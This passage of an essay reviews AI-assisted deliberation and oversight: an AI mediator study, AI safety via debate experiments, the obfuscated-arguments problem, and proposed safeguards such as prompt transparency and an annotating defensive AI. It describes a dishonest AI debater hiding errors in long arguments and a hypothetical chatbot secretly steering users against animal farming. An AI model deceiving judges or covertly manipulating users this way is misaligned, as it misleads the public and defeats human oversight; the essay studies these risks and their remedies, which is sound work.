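People in small groups wrote their opinions on a question about British politics. A language model drafted several statements meant to express the group's shared view, and a second model predicted how each member would rank them. The system combined the predicted rankings, as in an election, to choose a statement. Members then criticised it, and the system produced a revised version. Across the experiments, involving 5,734 people, participants preferred the AI's statements to ones written by human mediators 56% of the time. Their views also moved closer together. The revised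 statements gave weight to dissenters' criticisms. An online assembly representative of the British population produced similar results.

These results show that an AI can help people agree, but the system chooses statements by predicting which ones the group will accept. A group that disagreed about animal farming might all accept "farmers should treat their animals with respect" without resolving their dispute. A group whose members all shared a prejudice might get a clear and well-written statement of it. The participants also didn't need to learn anything new about the subject, since the system worked from what they had written.

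In a later essay, *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, Tessler and colleagues consider whether such tools could ease the trade-off between including many people, treating them equally and letting them deliberate properly. *The Challenge of Scaling Deliberation* investigates whether an online, AI-assisted moderator can produce the same effects as a face-to-face deliberative poll. An automated moderator that calls on quiet people would bring a discussion closer to Habermas's rule about equal chances to speak. It would also give its designers some control over thousands of conversations at once.

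### Setting AI advocates against each other

A debate is meant to expose what each side would prefer to leave out, whereas a mediator looks for what people can agree on. In *AI safety via debate* (2018), Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed training two AI systems to argue for opposing answers before a human judge. The winner is rewarded, so each side gains by exposing the other's omissions, and the judge doesn't have to check everything. If a claim about hens rests on ten studies, the opponent can attack the weakest, and the judge only has to examine that one. The proposal depends on lying being harder than refuting a lie.

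Their first experiment used images of handwritten digits. The judge was a simple program that saw only six pixels of each image. It identified 59.4% of the digits correctly from randomly chosen pixels, and 88.9% when two debaters took turns revealing the pixels, one arguing for the right digit and the other for a wrong one.

In later experiments, judges answered questions about long stories they couldn't read. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Julian Michael and colleagues, 2023), human debaters quoted passages to support their answers. Judges were right 84% of the time after a debate, compared with 74% after hearing from a single adviser who might be arguing for the wrong answer. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Akbir Khan and colleagues, 2024) used AI debaters. Human judges got 88% of the answers right, compared with 60% without help, and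 AI judges got 76%, compared with 48%.

Debate doesn't help with every task. Earlier experiments by Alicia Parrish and colleagues found that showing people short arguments for two competing answers did not help them answer hard reading questions. In 2024, Zachary Kenton and colleagues had weaker AI models judge debates between stronger ones. Debate worked better than a single adviser assigned at random to argue for the right or the wrong answer. But when the debaters had no text to quote that was hidden from the judge, debate wasn't consistently better than letting the judge answer alone.

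In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Salman Rahman and colleagues (2025) came closer to public controversy by testing how accurately people with differing prior beliefs judged factual claims about COVID-19. AI debate improved their accuracy by about 10% compared with a single AI adviser. The improvement was about 15% for people with mainstream beliefs but only about 5% for sceptics, who had more errors to correct.

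### Arguments too tangled to check

In 2020, Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano described a serious weakness of debate, which they called the problem of obfuscated arguments. A dishonest debater gives a long argument containing a mistake that neither side can find. Suppose the argument has a hundred steps and each looks 99% likely to be correct. If the errors are independent, the chance that every step is correct is only 0.99^100, or about 37%. Yet the judge will think any step the honest debater challenges is almost certainly correct. Telling judges to distrust long arguments won't solve the problem, because many sound arguments are long.

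In 2025, Jonah Brown-Cohen, Geoffrey Irving and Georgios Piliouras proposed a remedy in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, in which one system breaks a claim into smaller claims and the other estimates how likely each is to be true. They prove that an honest debater can then win without far more computing power than its opponent. The proof assumes, roughly, that the conclusion doesn't depend on tiny errors in the estimates. It is unclear whether this holds for arguments about ethics, since a small change in how much a hen's suffering matters could reverse a verdict that applies to billions of hens.

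Moral questions also lack the stories and answer keys that made these experiments possible. Opposing advocates can still catch each other inventing studies, hiding facts or relying on a premise that the judge rejects. But each advocate wins by convincing the judge, so both will argue from what the judge already believes. Before a jury of slaveholders, even an honest opponent of slavery might do best to argue that it was bad for cotton prices. If the jury then voted for abolition, an observer would learn something about slavery's effect on cotton prices, but not about whether slavery was wrong.

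### Labels that disclose the prompt, and systems that add what is missing

Most persuasion, unlike a debate, isn't arranged in advance. Tarsney proposes two safeguards for ordinary AI-generated content, both meant to bring people closer to the informed conditions he uses to define deception.

The first, "extreme transparency", requires such content to identify the exact version of the model, the prompt that produced it, and the full unedited output. A reader might get all this by scanning a code. They could then check the prompt for instructions to mislead, and compare the published text with the original output to see whether a campaign had cut an inconvenient paragraph.

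Enforcement would be difficult. A few sentences of text may be too short to carry a hidden watermark with so much information, so Tarsney thinks it is more promising for companies to keep records of what their systems produce. Record-keeping could work if a few regulated companies control the most capable models, but it would be much harder if anyone could download one. A prompt also wouldn't reveal a bias that came from training.

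The second safeguard is a defensive system, an AI that checks other systems' statements and adds notes with relevant context. If the newspaper columnist had used a chatbot to write about five considerations against farming, the defensive system might add a note about the ten on the other side. Developers could train such a system by rewarding notes that move people towards the views that others reached after long investigation. Unlike a debater, it wouldn't need an agreed question to respond to a misleading statement, and it might reply only once. It could also look for patterns across thousands of statements by the same model or company.

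Tarsney argues that defenders have a natural advantage. To mislead people, a persuader must work against what they would conclude if they were well informed, and liars have to keep their lies consistent. He notes that most scams fool very few of their targets, and that Einstein couldn't persuade the world to abolish nuclear weapons. But a persuader who misleads by selecting true statements has no lies to keep consistent, and the quiz experiments suggest that the truth's advantage can be modest. Tarsney also concedes that a dangerous AI might need to succeed only once or twice.

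Whoever runs the defensive system would also have to be neutral. Tarsney suggests attaching notes to all AI content, because officials who chose what to annotate could target views they disliked. Tarsney also suggests training the system on feedback from a random sample of the public. These measures would reduce political bias, but they wouldn't remove a moral error that most of the public shared, because the notes would leave out whatever the public considered irrelevant.

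### The farming chatbot under each procedure

Each procedure would bring a different part of the private chatbot's secret campaign against animal farming into the open.

| Procedure | What it would reveal | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Extreme transparency | The operator's instructions and any edits to the chatbot's replies | Biases from training, and whether the arguments are good |
| Defensive system | Facts and arguments that the chatbot left out | Considerations that its own trainers thought irrelevant |
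| Debate with an opposing AI | Whether the chatbot's case survives a capable reply | Flaws too tangled to find, and premises that the judge wrongly accepts |
| AI mediator | What supporters and opponents of farming can agree on | Whether what they agree on is right |
| Citizens' assembly | What people conclude after hearing both sides together | Prejudices that the whole country shares |

Transparency would expose the secret fastest, but an assembly could show how much the secret mattered. Suppose researchers keep a random group of people away from the chatbot during the campaign, and afterwards 70% of its users oppose farming. The researchers then hold two assemblies with the same briefings, one for users and one for the group that never talked to it.

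If 70% of both assemblies end up opposing farming, the chatbot may only have brought people to a view they would have reached anyway. If both end at 35%, many of the users probably converted only because they hadn't heard some of the arguments. And if the users stay at 70% while the others finish at 35%, hearing both sides has not undone the chatbot's influence, perhaps because it shaped how they weighed everything they heard later, as the first essays did for Hanna and Greta.

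The researchers could learn all this without deciding whether farming animals is wrong. But they would need to start before everyone in the country has talked to the chatbot, because the second assembly must be made up of people who haven't.
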